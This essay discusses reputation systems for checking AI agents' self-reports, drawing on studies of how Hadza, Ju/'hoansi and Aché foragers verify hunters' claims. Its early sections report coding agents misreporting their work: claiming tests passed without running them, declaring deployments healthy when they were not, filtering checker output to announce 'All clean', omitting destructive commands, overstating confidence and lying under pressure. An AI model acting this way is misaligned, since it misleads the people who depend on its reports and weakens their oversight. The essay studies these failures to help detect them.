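# Reputation systems for keeping self-reports honest among AI agents

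## Why agents' reports about themselves need checking

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone by taking actions such as running commands, sending email and paying for goods. Agents have begun to do business with one another, and much of what one agent knows about another comes from the other agent's own reports. A reputation system is one way to keep those reports honest. It collects what others have learned from past dealings with an agent and makes it available to the agent's next partner, much as an online marketplace shows buyers a seller's ratings.

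### One agent hires another

Suppose a small retailer's checkout page fails whenever a customer enters a foreign address. The retailer's purchasing agent hires a coding agent run by another company to fix it. Twenty minutes later, the coding agent reports that the job is done and all tests pass, and asks for its fee. (Tests are small programs that run the code and compare its output with the right answer.) The purchasing agent did not watch the work. Agents can already make deals like this. PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026) describes a service from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX where agents hire each other and settle the payment themselves.

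The coding agent here is the claimant, the agent that makes a self-report. A self-report is an agent's statement about its own abilities, actions, results, confidence or intentions. The buyer's agent is the listener, which must decide whether to rely on a report about something it did not see. There may also be a witness, an agent that observed what the report is about. For example, if the coding agent worked on a rented machine and the hosting platform's agent recorded every command, the platform's agent is a witness. Each agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

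Verifying a report means comparing it with evidence that the reporting agent does not control. If a coding agent claims that its repaired code passes the tests, the buyer's agent can verify this by copying the code to its own machine and running the tests there. Reading a log that the coding agent pasted into its reply would not count, because the coding agent controls what is in the log.

Suppose the platform's record shows that no test ran. The buyer's agent can withhold the fee or refuse to hire the coding agent again. Either would be a sanction, a penalty that others impose on an agent for what it did. Sanctions range from a reprimand to exclusion. The buyer's agent can also tell a second retailer's agent what happened. This is gossip, a statement by one agent to another about the conduct of a third. The term doesn't imply that the statement is idle or false. The coding agent's reputation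 is what the second retailer's agent then believes about the coding agent's past and uses to decide whether to hire it.

Real coding agents also send reports like this one, which their own records don't support. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines recorded sessions in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent conceded. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to a different place from the one the developer's request pointed to, so the work had not been delivered. Another reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" when the health check was for the older version, which was still running. A third announced "All clean" after filtering a code checker's output down to a line that gave only the number of files checked,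 236, and not what the checker had found. Each agent had done real work and had real evidence, but the evidence supported a slightly different claim from the one it made.

The collection includes only reports that a developer noticed, so it shows what forms such claims take but not how often they occur. However, Yang and colleagues found at least one unsupported or false claim in 37% of a separate sample of 435 reports. Such claims can also damage later work, because an agent that resumes the job the next day, with no memory of the first session, will read the report and build on it.

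### Five kinds of self-report

How a listener can check a self-report depends on what the report is about.

An agent might report an ability, such as "I can repair checkout pages of this type". The listener can check this by setting a trial task to which it already knows the answer, or by looking at how the claimant did on comparable jobs. The claimant's own estimate is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had language models predict whether they would succeed at given tasks. Every model tested was overconfident, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The models' decisions about which tasks to take on were roughly rational given their estimates, so their bad decisions came mainly from overconfidence. A coding agent with this fault would accept the retailer's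 job in good faith and then fail at it.

In a report of conduct, an agent describes what it did, for example "I ran the full test suite and changed no other files." A record of the agent's actions can show whether the report is true, provided someone other than the agent keeps the record. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) applies this check to coding agents by comparing each agent's final message with the log of its commands. The method counts runs in which the agent claims that the tests pass without having run any. It also counts misleading omissions, in which the agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

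A listener can check a report of a result, such as "the checkout page now accepts foreign addresses", by trying what the agent delivered. The difficulty is how much the listener has to try. In one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up against a stand-in for the real program. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin should start normally, but the user's next attempt hung. Some results also take time to show, such as whether the repaired page will keep working on the busiest shopping day of the year.

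Checking an agent's stated confidence takes many reports, because a coding agent that gives itself a 90% chance of success and fails may still have judged the odds correctly. Of a hundred jobs that the agent rated at 90%, about ninety should succeed. If only sixty do, the listener should discount the agent's percentages. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time had predicted 77%. Asking again once the work is finished may not help, since estimates made before the agents started tended to separate successes from failures somewhat better than the usual review afterwards.

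An agent's reports about its intentions have the least evidence to check them against. The coding agent may promise to fix any fault that turns up within a month, or to delete the customer records it saw while working. The listener has nothing to compare the promise with when the agent makes it. Later conduct can reveal a broken promise, but the listener may still be unable to tell whether the agent lied or its circumstances changed. A record of past behaviour gives the listener only limited help. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes CoopEval, an experiment in which six language models played one another in games that mix shared and opposed interests, under several sets of rules. When the rules let them see a partner's earlier moves with others, the models expressed doubt in their written reasoning about other players' intentions or strategies far more often than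 under any other rules.

### Honest reports and accurate ones

A report is honest if it matches what the claimant has grounds to believe, and accurate if it matches the facts. Honest reports are usually accurate, but a report can be one without the other.

An agent's report can be honest but wrong. The coding agent writes tests for the address fault, sees them pass and reports that the page is repaired. But a customer in Japan still cannot pay, because no test covered the Japanese postcode format. Such failures are common. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software in stages, about three quarters of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, against 50.4% of all stages, so an agent's success on its own tests was almost no guide to whether the feature worked. An agent that knew these figures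 could honestly report "my tests pass", but it could hardly report "the feature works" on that evidence alone.

A report can be accurate without being honest. Suppose the coding agent reports that all tests pass without having run any, and the buyer's agent then runs them and finds that they do pass. The report happened to be true, so a listener that compares reports only with outcomes would find no fault and would hire the coding agent again, though its next report might be false. To catch this agent, the listener needs a record of what it did, because the code doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests.

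Judging a report's honesty by its grounds, meaning what the agent's own records supported at the time, avoids having to decide whether the program meant to deceive. Yang and colleagues similarly count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what they establish, and they add that an unsupported claim may still be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different standard, the model's own beliefs, and measures honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate on this test but no more honest, and many leading models that did well on tests of truthfulness lied under pressure. The models tested date from early 2025, but the result is still a warning against assuming that more capable agents will report more honestly.

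Reporting accurately is separate from doing the job well. An agent that writes "I could not repair the page" has failed at the task but given a good report. The plugin agent could easily have done something similar by stating that start-up had succeeded against the stand-in but still had to be checked in the real program.

### Strangers, single meetings and speed

So far, the main safeguard against inaccurate self-reports has been a person who objects. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and identified moments when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. One recurring problem was inaccurate self-reporting, in which an agent claims to have finished work that is incomplete or unverified. Problems of all kinds became rarer per message between February 2025 and April 2026, but inaccurate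 self-reporting made up a growing share of those that remained. In the minority of sessions that showed how a problem ended, the agent corrected itself unprompted in 3% of cases and after the developer objected in 91%. Tang and colleagues doubt that developers can keep up with continuous review as agents take on longer jobs in the background.

The problem is harder when the two agents have different operators. A company that runs both can give them the same instructions, read both sets of logs and replace whichever one misbehaves. The retailer can't do any of this with another firm's coding agent, and that firm gets paid when the retailer's agent believes the report. The designer of the platform where the agents meet is not much better placed. Tewolde points out that such a designer may have little control over the agents' goals.

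Agents that meet only once also have less reason to treat each other well. In CoopEval, a score of 0 meant that everyone acted selfishly and 1 meant that everyone cooperated. The models averaged 0.072 when they played a single round with no further rules, and 0.587 when the same partners met over many rounds. The experiment measured cooperation, not truthfulness, so it is evidence about the motive to mislead a partner but not about how often an agent would act on it. The coding agent that expects never to deal with the retailer again is in the same position as the models that played a single round, unless its next customer learns how it behaved.

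Speed makes checking harder. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect a layer of the economy in which agents transact faster and in greater numbers than people can directly oversee. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, developers already needed an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up a disputed report. A person can do that for one job a day, but hardly for the hundreds of small purchases an agent might make in the same time.

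Consumer agents already act for people on a large scale. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's personal agent in its first six weeks. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of over $200. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened its rival agents, Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December 2026. Dots can send email and make purchases for their users. These agents still deal largely with websites built for people. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard that would let a consumer's agent deal directly with a business's agent, though Meta's finance chief expects businesses to adopt it unevenly.

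### Why forager camps are a useful comparison

People had to judge one another's claims about unseen events long before courts or written records existed, and hunter-gatherer camps are the best-studied example. *Eating Christmas in the Kalahari* (Lee, 1969) describes the custom among the !Kung of southern Africa, who now ask to be called the Ju/'hoansi. A hunter comes home with news of a kill that nobody else saw, and the next morning four or five people go out to cut up the carcass and carry back the meat. As in the coding case, there is a claimant, several listeners, and evidence that the listeners can inspect. The hunter's neighbours have no judge or file to consult, but they can inspect the carcass, talk among themselves and change how they treat him. Agents of different operators could in principle do the same.

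The comparison has limits, and the clearest is group size. Lee counted about 150 people in seven camps around the waterhole where he worked, and one of the young men could list the camps family by family. Muse alone has more than sixty thousand times as many users.

Those 150 people also kept their identities for life. Lee met one old man whose nickname meant "spear" because he had speared a man to death thirty years earlier, and he carried that name wherever he went. But an operator can shut down a coding agent with a bad record and restart the same program under a new name.

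The last difference is that checking the hunter's claim takes almost no extra effort, because the party has to walk out to the carcass for the meat anyway, and everyone in camp eats what they bring back. When the buyer's agent reruns the tests, the retailer alone pays for the computing time, and the coding agent's other customers learn nothing unless the buyer's agent passes the result on.

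## How forager camps check a hunter's claim

The Ju/'hoansi have a set way of announcing a kill, which Lee learned from /gaugo, a man of about his own age. (The strokes and exclamation marks in Ju/'hoansi names stand for click sounds.)

### From the fireside to the carcass

A hunter who has made a kill must not boast of it. He comes home and sits in silence until someone comes to his fire and asks what he saw that day. He answers quietly that he is no good at hunting and saw nothing, pauses, and adds "just a little tiny one". The man who asked smiles to himself, because he now knows the hunter has killed something big.

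When the party of four or five reaches the animal the next morning, they look it over and complain. One asks whether the hunter has dragged them all this way for a pile of bones, and another regrets giving up a day in the shade. The hunter has to agree, and may suggest cooking the liver and leaving the rest to the hyenas. Then they butcher the animal and carry the meat back, and everyone eats. The party insults the meat to keep a good hunter from growing arrogant, not because they think it is poor.

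People check a hunter's claim against the carcass, since he can't change the animal's size or the amount of fat on it. For most large game, the butchers first cut at the breastbone, which shows how fat the animal is. On a fat animal the knife passes through a white layer up to an inch thick, while on a thin one it quickly reaches bone. Several people see the result at once. More see the meat when the owners of the kill share it out, which can take two hours of arranging and rearranging the piles while the recipients watch.

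Lee got this account from people describing what a hunter should do. Tomazo, a fine hunter and one of Lee's most reliable informants, confirmed it. Hakekgose, a Tswana man who had grown up among the Ju/'hoansi, had heard the same grumbling about animals he shot. This is good evidence that the custom existed, but weaker evidence of how closely hunters followed it, since Lee's article does not record a series of actual returns from hunts.

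Hunters elsewhere also fetch large animals in groups. The Hadza are a people of about a thousand in northern Tanzania, and perhaps a quarter of them still get most of their food by hunting and gathering. In *Eat first, share later*, Berbesque, Wood and colleagues (2016) followed Hadza men on trips out of camp. The men usually went alone, but on all five trips where they ate from a large carcass, they were in groups averaging about four people. Most of those groups had set out to fetch an animal a hunter had killed earlier.

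A carcass can confirm a hunter's report of a kill, but it gives little evidence of his ability. *Age-dependency in hunting ability among the Ache of Eastern Paraguay*, by Walker, Hill and colleagues, divides hunting ability into finding prey and killing it once found. A dead antelope shows that its hunter did both on one day, but not how often he found nothing or missed on other days.

### Honest but not literally true

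The hunter's answer is literally false, because he has killed something big and says he saw something tiny. But /gaugo concludes from it that there is a big animal in the bush, which the hunter has grounds to believe and expects him to conclude. Because both men know the convention, the report is honest in what it conveys.

A hunter could still lie within the convention by murmuring about a tiny kill when he had killed nothing. His neighbours would find out the next morning, when they walked to the spot and saw no carcass.

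The convention loses some detail. Lee doesn't say how a hunter announces an animal that really is tiny, and if he uses the same words, the listener may not be able to tell a tiny animal from a large one until morning. But the hunter could probably carry a small animal home himself, so leaving the carcass in the bush suggests it is large. A vague report also does little harm when the listeners are about to see the carcass.

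AI agents may also use words by convention. One firm's coding agents might write "done" when they have finished the code, while another firm's write it only after testing and delivering it. A purchasing agent that has dealt only with the second firm will wrongly assume that the first firm's "done" means the code has been tested and delivered, even though neither firm's agents are lying. /gaugo had a lifetime to learn what a hunter means by "tiny", but agents that meet only once need someone, such as the platform's designer, to define such words beforehand.

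### The Christmas ox

Lee did not yet know the convention when his neighbours used it on him. He had refused to share his food all year to avoid disturbing the diet he was studying, and people called him a miser. To thank them, he bought an ox for the Christmas feast. It weighed about 1,200 pounds, and he calculated that each of the 150 people he expected would get at least four pounds of meat.

The next day a woman named Ben!a asked Lee whether he expected people to eat "that bag of bones". In the evening /gaugo and the other young men told him that the ox was thin to the point of death. By bedtime about eight people had said something similar, and Lee decided to find an independent judge. Early next morning Halingisi, a Tswana cattle owner, took him aside before he could ask. Halingisi said the ox had been a beauty when it was younger but was now "thin to the point of death", the same words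 /gaugo had used. Lee had suspected Ben!a and /gaugo of teasing him, but Halingisi seemed impartial. Tomazo then told him that people would eat Christmas with a heavy heart, and an older man with a reputation for fierceness warned that so little meat would start a fight. Lee searched for a second animal, failed to find one, and thought of spending Christmas alone in the bush with his wife.

On Christmas morning Lee asked /gaugo to make the breastbone cut. The knife went into white fat that Lee estimated was two inches thick. /gaugo still insisted that the animal was a wreck, then he and everyone else burst out laughing. The meat fed the whole gathering for two days and two nights.

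Lee had treated each new opinion as further evidence, which would have been reasonable if his informants had judged the ox separately. If eight people each misjudge cattle three times in ten and judge separately, all eight will be wrong in about one case in 15,000 (0.3⁸). If they are all repeating one story, they will all be wrong whenever the story is. Lee took Halingisi to be independent because he was an outsider who knew cattle, but Halingisi lived among the same people and had come unasked. A purchasing agent that collects eight references from agents with a common operator has the same problem.

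The informants also knew that everyone at the feast would see the ox cut open, and the joke depended on it. Even a check that is certain to happen discourages false reports only if the claimant loses something when caught, and Lee's neighbours lost nothing. The same insults would have misled none of the neighbours, but Lee believed them and changed his plans. The reports were therefore dishonest towards him, even if they were meant to teach him humility.

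### How well campmates know a hunter

The people who go to the carcass check one claim about one animal. Over the years, campmates also form a view of who hunts well, and they rely on that reputation when there is no carcass to inspect. *A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018) tested how closely such reputations match the skills of Hadza men. About nine in ten Hadza hunting trips are solitary, so campmates seldom see those skills in use.

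The researchers photographed the hunters and showed the pictures, in private, to men and women in 13 camps. They set aside any hunter whom the interviewee could not name, or had not lived with in the past two years. The interviewee then picked out the best hunter from the remaining photographs, then the best of those left, and so on down to the last. This produced 67 usable lists covering 71 hunters. A hunter's score on a list was

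(L − p) / L

where L is the number of hunters on the list and p is his place in it. A man in 25th place out of 50 scores 0.5, and a man in last place scores 0. His reputation is the average of his scores on all the lists that include him.

To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split the 67 lists into two groups 10,000 times. Each time, they ranked the hunters by reputation using each group separately and compared the two rankings. The average correlation was 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The lowest was 0.78.

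Two groups can agree this closely even if their members disagree a good deal, because personal quirks cancel out in an average. By the standard formula for pooled ratings, the averages of two groups this size would correlate at 0.89 even if any two people's lists correlated at only about 0.2. When the researchers compared the lists in pairs, 87% of the correlations were positive. Eight interviewees tended to disagree with both the majority and one another, and the researchers could not tell whether they held different opinions or had grown bored and picked at random.

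Agreement also doesn't show that the interviewees were right, since they could all have drawn on the same mistaken source. The anthropologist Robert Kelly has suggested that people asked for the best hunter may name a good all-round man. Dan Sperber, commenting on Cognition and Culture's *Success or Prestige* (2009), gives the example of diviners, some of whom are reputed to be more reliable than others, although the reputation has nothing to do with the facts. Word of mouth could also give Hadza hunters reputations that don't match their skill. The Hadza change camps about six times a year on average and readily give opinions on the foraging skills of people in other camps, according to *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men*. An interviewee may therefore have heard that a man was a good hunter before living with him. The 67 lists would then contain far fewer than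 67 independent judgements, and Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues had no way to tell how many.

So they needed a measure that did not depend on anyone's opinion. They gave the hunters four tests:

- shooting nine arrows at a cardboard target, three each from 10, 20 and 30 metres
- drawing a bow as hard as they could against a scale
- naming 21 animals from recordings of their calls
- reading an eye chart

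Hunters with better reputations drew a bow with more force, shot more accurately and knew more animal calls, but they did not have better eyesight. Age and these three skills together accounted for 44% of the variation in reputation among the men. Some of the rest probably reflects skills that the researchers did not test, such as tracking and stealth, and some must be luck and error. Still, people who had rarely seen these men hunt ranked them in an order that partly matched their performance with a bow.

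The match was much looser for ordinary hunters. When the researchers left out the 27 men whose reputations lay furthest from the average, good or bad, the share of variance explained, adjusted for the number of predictors, fell from 40% to 24%. Only strength remained a statistically significant predictor. Some weakening was inevitable, because a relationship is harder to detect in a smaller, more uniform group. But strength is also the only tested skill that campmates can judge by looking at a man, so an ordinary hunter's reputation may depend as much on his build as on what they know about his hunting.

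A coding agent's reputation may likewise rest on something easy to see, such as fluent writing or a well-known operator. A designer can check for this as Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues did with hunters, by comparing agents' reputations with their results on trial tasks. The designer should also compare the middling agents separately, because a few excellent and terrible ones can make the whole system look accurate.

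### How many days it takes to judge by results

Counting what hunters bring home is a slow way to rank them, as Kim Hill and Keith Kintigh showed in 2009. According to the abstract that Cognition and Culture reprints, they used records of more than 14,000 days of hunting by the Aché of Paraguay, collected over 27 years. They repeatedly sampled these records to see how many days it takes to tell one man's skill from another's.

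Aché hunters bring home game on 48% of days, yet Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues report that estimating a man's average daily catch to within 20% takes 260 days of records. For the !Kung, who get meat on fewer than 27% of hunting days, it takes more than 600.

The numbers are so large because successes are rare and luck varies. Suppose that a hunter makes a kill on a share p of his days, and that each day's luck is independent of the last. To estimate p to within a fifth of its true value, with 95% confidence, an observer needs about

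96 × (1 − p) / p

days. At 48% this comes to about 104 days. Hill and Kintigh's figure is higher, presumably because the size of the catch varies as well. Hadza men kill large game on 3% of days at most, and at that rate the formula gives about 3,100 days, or more than eight years of hunting every day.

Few campmates could watch one man long enough to judge his skill. Smith (2019) notes in *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers And The Evolution Of Human Cooperation* that Hadza camps break up and re-form so often that a person still lives with only about a fifth of the same people a year later. Hill and Kintigh concluded that some members of such societies cannot tell hunters apart by skill, and that earlier studies had found a link between reputation and catch mainly because a few very good or very bad hunters stood out.

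The Hadza tests only partly support this. Pooled rankings reflected skill, and to some extent still did when the extreme cases were excluded. Pooling probably helps because people who lived with a hunter at different times saw different runs of his luck. Campmates may also use evidence other than the catch. In another comment on the Hill and Kintigh paper, Christophe Heintz suggested that people can recognise a good method by understanding why it works, without counting successes. For example, listeners can assess a hunter's account of how he followed a wounded animal even if the animal got away.

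The same arithmetic applies to an agent's customers. If a coding agent succeeds at half its jobs, a buyer needs the results of about 96 jobs to estimate that rate to within a fifth of its true value, and few buyers will hire one agent that often. Buyers can pool their results, as campmates seem to do, or examine how the agent worked as well as whether it succeeded. Pooling fails if the agent changes while the results are being collected. A hunter's skill changes over decades, but an operator can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the earlier results then describe a different program.

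### Food that never reaches camp

The carcass check works because a hunter cannot eat an antelope alone, but when he can finish the food himself, his neighbours may never learn that he found any. To measure how much this matters, Berbesque and colleagues walked five to ten metres behind Hadza men from when they left camp until they returned, and recorded everything the men ate. Their data cover 75 men and 146 person-days between 2001 and 2013.

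The men ate an average of 2,405 kilocalories per trip, about 90% of what a Hadza man burns in a day. A few enormous meals pull this average up, and on half the trips a man ate 910 kilocalories or less. Honey made up 85% of the total. The share eaten on the spot depended heavily on the kind of food:

| Food | Share eaten before returning to camp |
|---|---|
| Berries | 99% |
| Honey | 84% |
| Baobab fruit | 63% |
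| Small game | 55% |
| Large game | under 1% |

When a man comes home with nothing, the camp can't infer that he found nothing. It can inspect nearly all of the meat from a large animal, but less than half from small ones and very little of the honey. A man who eats his small game in the bush will look like a worse hunter than one who carries it home, so a reputation for hunting may partly measure willingness to share.

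Eating alone becomes a misleading omission if the man lets others think he is hungry and has had no luck. Berbesque and colleagues recorded what men ate but not what they said about it afterwards. People's general statements about eating alone can also be a poor guide to what they do. Lorna Marshall, who lived with the !Kung before Lee did, wrote that the idea shocked them and that they said it was for lions, yet she also recorded hunters eating away from camp.

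Australian Geographic's *Hunter-gatherer men not the selfless providers we thought* describes the Martu of Western Australia, whose men also hunt alone or in pairs. They eat only a little while out and bring most of the catch home. A researcher who worked with them thinks an important reason is concern for how others will see them. If so, reputation can influence what a man does when nobody is watching. But this is one researcher's interpretation in a magazine article, and the Hadza men ate well in the bush even though they too had reputations to protect.

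Agents' work divides much as large and small game do. When a retailer pays for a repair to its checkout page, its agent will see the repaired page because the retailer needs it. The retailer's agent has no such reason to look at what the coding agent did along the way, such as copying customer records or leaving a test half finished. Anything the buyer doesn't collect will go unchecked unless someone arranges to check it.

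### Who tells the fewest lies

A camp might need less of this checking if its members knew who was truthful. In *Hadza Hunter-Gatherers Disagree on Perceptions of Moral Character*, Smith and Apicella asked 94 Hadza in 12 camps to rank their campmates using photographs. They asked "Who tells the fewest lies?", and also who shares the most food, who works the hardest to get food, who has the best heart and who is the best hunter. Two people refused to rank anyone on honesty, saying that everyone in their camp was a liar.

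Smith measured agreement among the judges in each camp with a coefficient that runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The median across camps was 0.40 for hunting, 0.25 for hard work, and 0.19 for each of honesty, generosity and good heart. The 0.19 overstates agreement on honesty, because random rankings also score above zero in a small camp. Smith therefore estimated the correlation between two judges' rankings in a camp of eight. It was 0.23 for hunting and 0.04 for honesty, so knowing how one person ranked others' honesty would barely help predict another person's ranking.

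Smith favors the explanation that Hadza individuals differ little in any lasting way and behave better or worse depending on the company they are in. In separate experiments, the amount a person gave to a common pot in one year did not predict what they gave in a later year, but the generosity of their current campmates did. Smith also considers that people may be consistently good to some campmates and bad to others, in which case each judge could be right about their own dealings.

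People may also agree more about hunting skill than about honesty because the evidence differs. The whole camp sees and eats the meat from a kill, whereas a lie may be known only to the person who caught it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because sharing food is easy to observe, yet people agreed no better about who was generous than about who was honest.

The Hadza judges largely agreed that hard work and generosity are part of having a good heart. They agreed less about honesty, and some tended to give a lower rank for good heart to the people they had ranked as more truthful.

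If foragers who live a few metres apart in camps of about thirty can't agree on who is truthful, a platform can't assume that a general honesty score averaged from its users' impressions will measure anything. A count of specific reports that someone has verified would be a safer basis for a reputation system.

Lee, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, and Smith do not report how often a man announces a kill that the carcass then contradicts. To find out, a researcher would have to record each announcement before the party leaves, work out what the hunter meant, and compare that with the animal. Smith does pass on anecdotes of Hadza hunters bringing meat into camp after dark to avoid sharing it, or asking to hide a carcass under a researcher's vehicle. Yang and colleagues at least have a count of false claims for coding agents, but the argument that the carcass keeps hunters honest rests on how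 easily neighbours would catch a hunter who sent them to fetch an animal that did not exist.

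## How forager camps reward hunters and restrain boasting

A hunter who never invents a kill could still exaggerate smaller things, such as how hard the hunt was or how often he succeeds. How tempting that is depends on what he gains from being known as a good hunter and on what his campmates do when he claims too much.

### What a good hunter gains

People in small-scale societies usually prefer good hunters as mates and allies, and good hunters usually have more children, according to earlier work that Bishop, McGrosky and colleagues (2023) review in *What does prey harvest composition signal to a social audience?*

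Skill in hunting can also bring influence. *Norm Enforcement among the Ju/'hoansi Bushmen* (Wiessner 2005) describes people whom their campmates call "strong". They are persuasive, good at settling quarrels, and usually good hunters, gatherers, musicians or healers. One man had married into a village and become its leader through his skill in hunting, healing, music and mediation. As he aged, his neighbours accused him of taking more than his share and secretly consuming tea and sugar, and some tried to depose him. Each time his standing was about to reach a new low, he recovered his influence by killing and sharing a large animal and performing brilliantly for tourists, and he died before his neighbours could remove him.

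The rewards seem smaller in the most egalitarian societies. *Status does not predict stress among Hadza hunter-gatherer men* cites evidence that Hadza men with better hunting reputations had younger wives. But the link between hunting and number of children is less clear among the Hadza and the Batek of Malaysia than in many other groups. *To the hunter go the spoils?* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and colleagues, 2020) also found no evidence that Hadza men with good hunting reputations, or their wives, were better nourished than others.

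### Why hunters give the meat away

If a hunter's household eats no better than its neighbours, it is puzzling that he goes after large animals that the whole camp will eat. His motive affects whether he has a reason to exaggerate his success. Exaggerating brings no extra meat to a man who hunts only to feed his children, but it benefits a man who hunts to impress people whenever they believe him.

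The traditional explanation, family provisioning, is that men hunt to feed their wives and children. Critics objected that men could feed their families better in other ways, and cited an estimate that Aché men would get more energy from processing palm trees than from hunting. Gurven and Hill (2009), in *Why Do Men Hunt?*, found two mistakes in that estimate. A laboratory had misjudged how much of the palm fibre was edible, and the calculation left out the time spent looking for a usable palm, when only about one in 35 is usable. With these mistakes corrected, palms yield about 1,050 kilocalories an hour. Aché men get about 830 from hunting alone and 1,340 from their usual mixture of meat, honey, fruit and larvae. Hadza men get about 1,500 from large game and at most 1,170 from small game and trapping, so they don't give up energy by hunting large game.

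Provisioning alone doesn't explain why so much of the meat goes to other families. One explanation is that sharing is reciprocal and works as a kind of insurance. A hunter gives meat away when he succeeds and receives shares of other men's kills when he fails. Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, argued that evidence from the !Kung, Aché and Hadza does not support this. *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) reports further data that don't fit the insurance idea and observes that a successful hunter does not control who gets his meat. If so, he can't reserve it for people who will repay him. The paper proposes instead that he hunts to become a more desirable neighbour.

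Gurven and Hill disagree. Hawkes and her colleagues had found no relationship between the total a Hadza hunter gave and the total he received, but comparing totals can miss repayment between particular pairs of men. When Gurven and Hill looked at pairs, they found that hunters tended to give more to those who gave to them. They also point out that for the largest animals, the hunter's own family received an average of 29.9 kilograms per kill and other families 13.5, which suggests that he has some control over how the meat is divided. Among the Hiwi of Venezuela, they estimate that 35–45% of the game and fish a man shared came back from the receiving family because he had shared it, after allowing for kinship and distance.

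The Aché are a partial exception. On forest treks, what one family gives another does not predict what it gets back. But Aché informants say that a man must try to hunt to get a share, and they warn teenage boys that those who don't hunt won't be fed. A researcher who only weighs meat would miss this repayment, because a man can earn his share on a day when he brings back nothing.

Another explanation is tolerated theft. A man who has eaten his fill has less reason to defend the rest of a carcass than his hungry neighbours have to take it, so he lets them. This fits the frequent demands for food that anthropologists record in many camps. The theory's main weakness, as Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022) note in *Why Hunt?*, is that it doesn't explain why a man would pursue an animal he expects others to take when he could look for food he can keep.

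They also asked 110 Hadza adults about their own reasons. The interviewer showed pictures of seven possible reasons for sharing food outside the household and asked whether each one applied. Almost everyone said yes to everything, and no reason drew more than four noes. The answers differed much more when people had to choose the three most important:

| Reason for sharing | Share of people who put it in their top three |
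|---|---|
| Others will share with me later | 73% |
| The food will rot | 55% |
| To show that I am generous | 50% |
| To share with attractive women or men | 41% |
| People will complain if I don't | 30% |
| People ask for food | 28% |
| To show that I am good at getting food | 22% |

If people had chosen at random, each reason would have been in their top three 43% of the time. Reciprocity was far above that level, while complaints and requests were well below it, which counts against tolerated theft. But these are self-reports, and people may not know their motives or may prefer flattering ones. When the interviewer asked an open question about why they shared, the most common kind of answer was that they were good people. The contrast with the ranked answers is useful for questioning AI agents too. A buyer's agent that asks a coding agent whether it cares about speed, security and low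 cost will probably be told yes to all three, and would learn more by asking it to rank them.

### Hunting as a display

The remaining explanation is that men hunt to be noticed. In the original "showing-off" version, a man goes after large, unpredictable prizes because people pay attention to someone who may feed them all. In a later version, the kill is a costly signal, believable because anyone who lacked the quality it shows would lose by imitating it.

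The standard example comes from the Meriam, who live on islands in the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea. *Why men trophy hunt* contrasts their two ways of getting green turtles. When turtles come ashore to lay eggs, men, women and children all collect them. Only men hunt turtles at sea, where they pay for the boat trip and have to dive in after the animal. An unskilled man would probably come home with nothing, so a turtle caught at sea is evidence of skill, unlike one collected on the beach. Gurven and Hill accept that Meriam men also fish for large prey at a lower rate of return than women get from shellfish and small fish. They consider the finding new and say researchers still need to establish how often men elsewhere make the same choice.

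In *Costly signaling and the handicap principle in hunter-gatherer research* (2019), Stibbard-Hawkes objects that anthropologists have put too much effort into showing that hunters lose something by hunting. Such a loss does not prove that a behaviour is a signal, and a signal can be honest even if honest senders lose nothing, provided that a faker would. Stibbard-Hawkes also objects that anthropologists have rarely specified which quality hunting reveals, or looked closely enough at how well it reaches an audience and helps that audience judge. This last objection is serious because it takes hundreds of days of records to tell one man's catch rate from another's. Stibbard-Hawkes suggests that hunting may serve to build a reputation rather than to advertise hunting skill.

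The reward could be a reputation for generosity. Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella cite a 2015 study of the Martu by Bliege Bird and Power for this idea, and list it among studies in which productive foragers' households got little extra food for their work. Their own interviews with the Hadza partly support the idea, since the Hadza ranked showing generosity well above showing skill as a reason to share. However, when asked why they hunt or gather, 63% of the men and 48% of the women put showing skill in their top three reasons.

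In *A cost for signaling*, Stibbard-Hawkes, Amir and Apicella (2023) tested whether people would give up food to show skill. They offered 196 Hadza adults an aiming game and a searching game, and varied whether players had to give up honey and whether winners got a coloured bracelet that others could see. The aiming game was popular when it was free, but people were generally unwilling to give up honey to keep playing either game. Men and people under 37 were more willing than others, as signalling theory predicts. A bracelet from a visitor's game may mean much less to a Hadza audience than an antelope does.

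Bishop and colleagues showed 52 Aché people drawings of hunters beside their kills and asked which man was stronger, which would bring more meat in future, and which they would prefer as a companion on a forest trek or as a husband for a daughter. When each hunter had killed one animal, people favoured the man whose animal was larger or harder to kill. Prey that was hard to find counted against a hunter, perhaps because several of those species, such as tortoises and snakes, provide little food.

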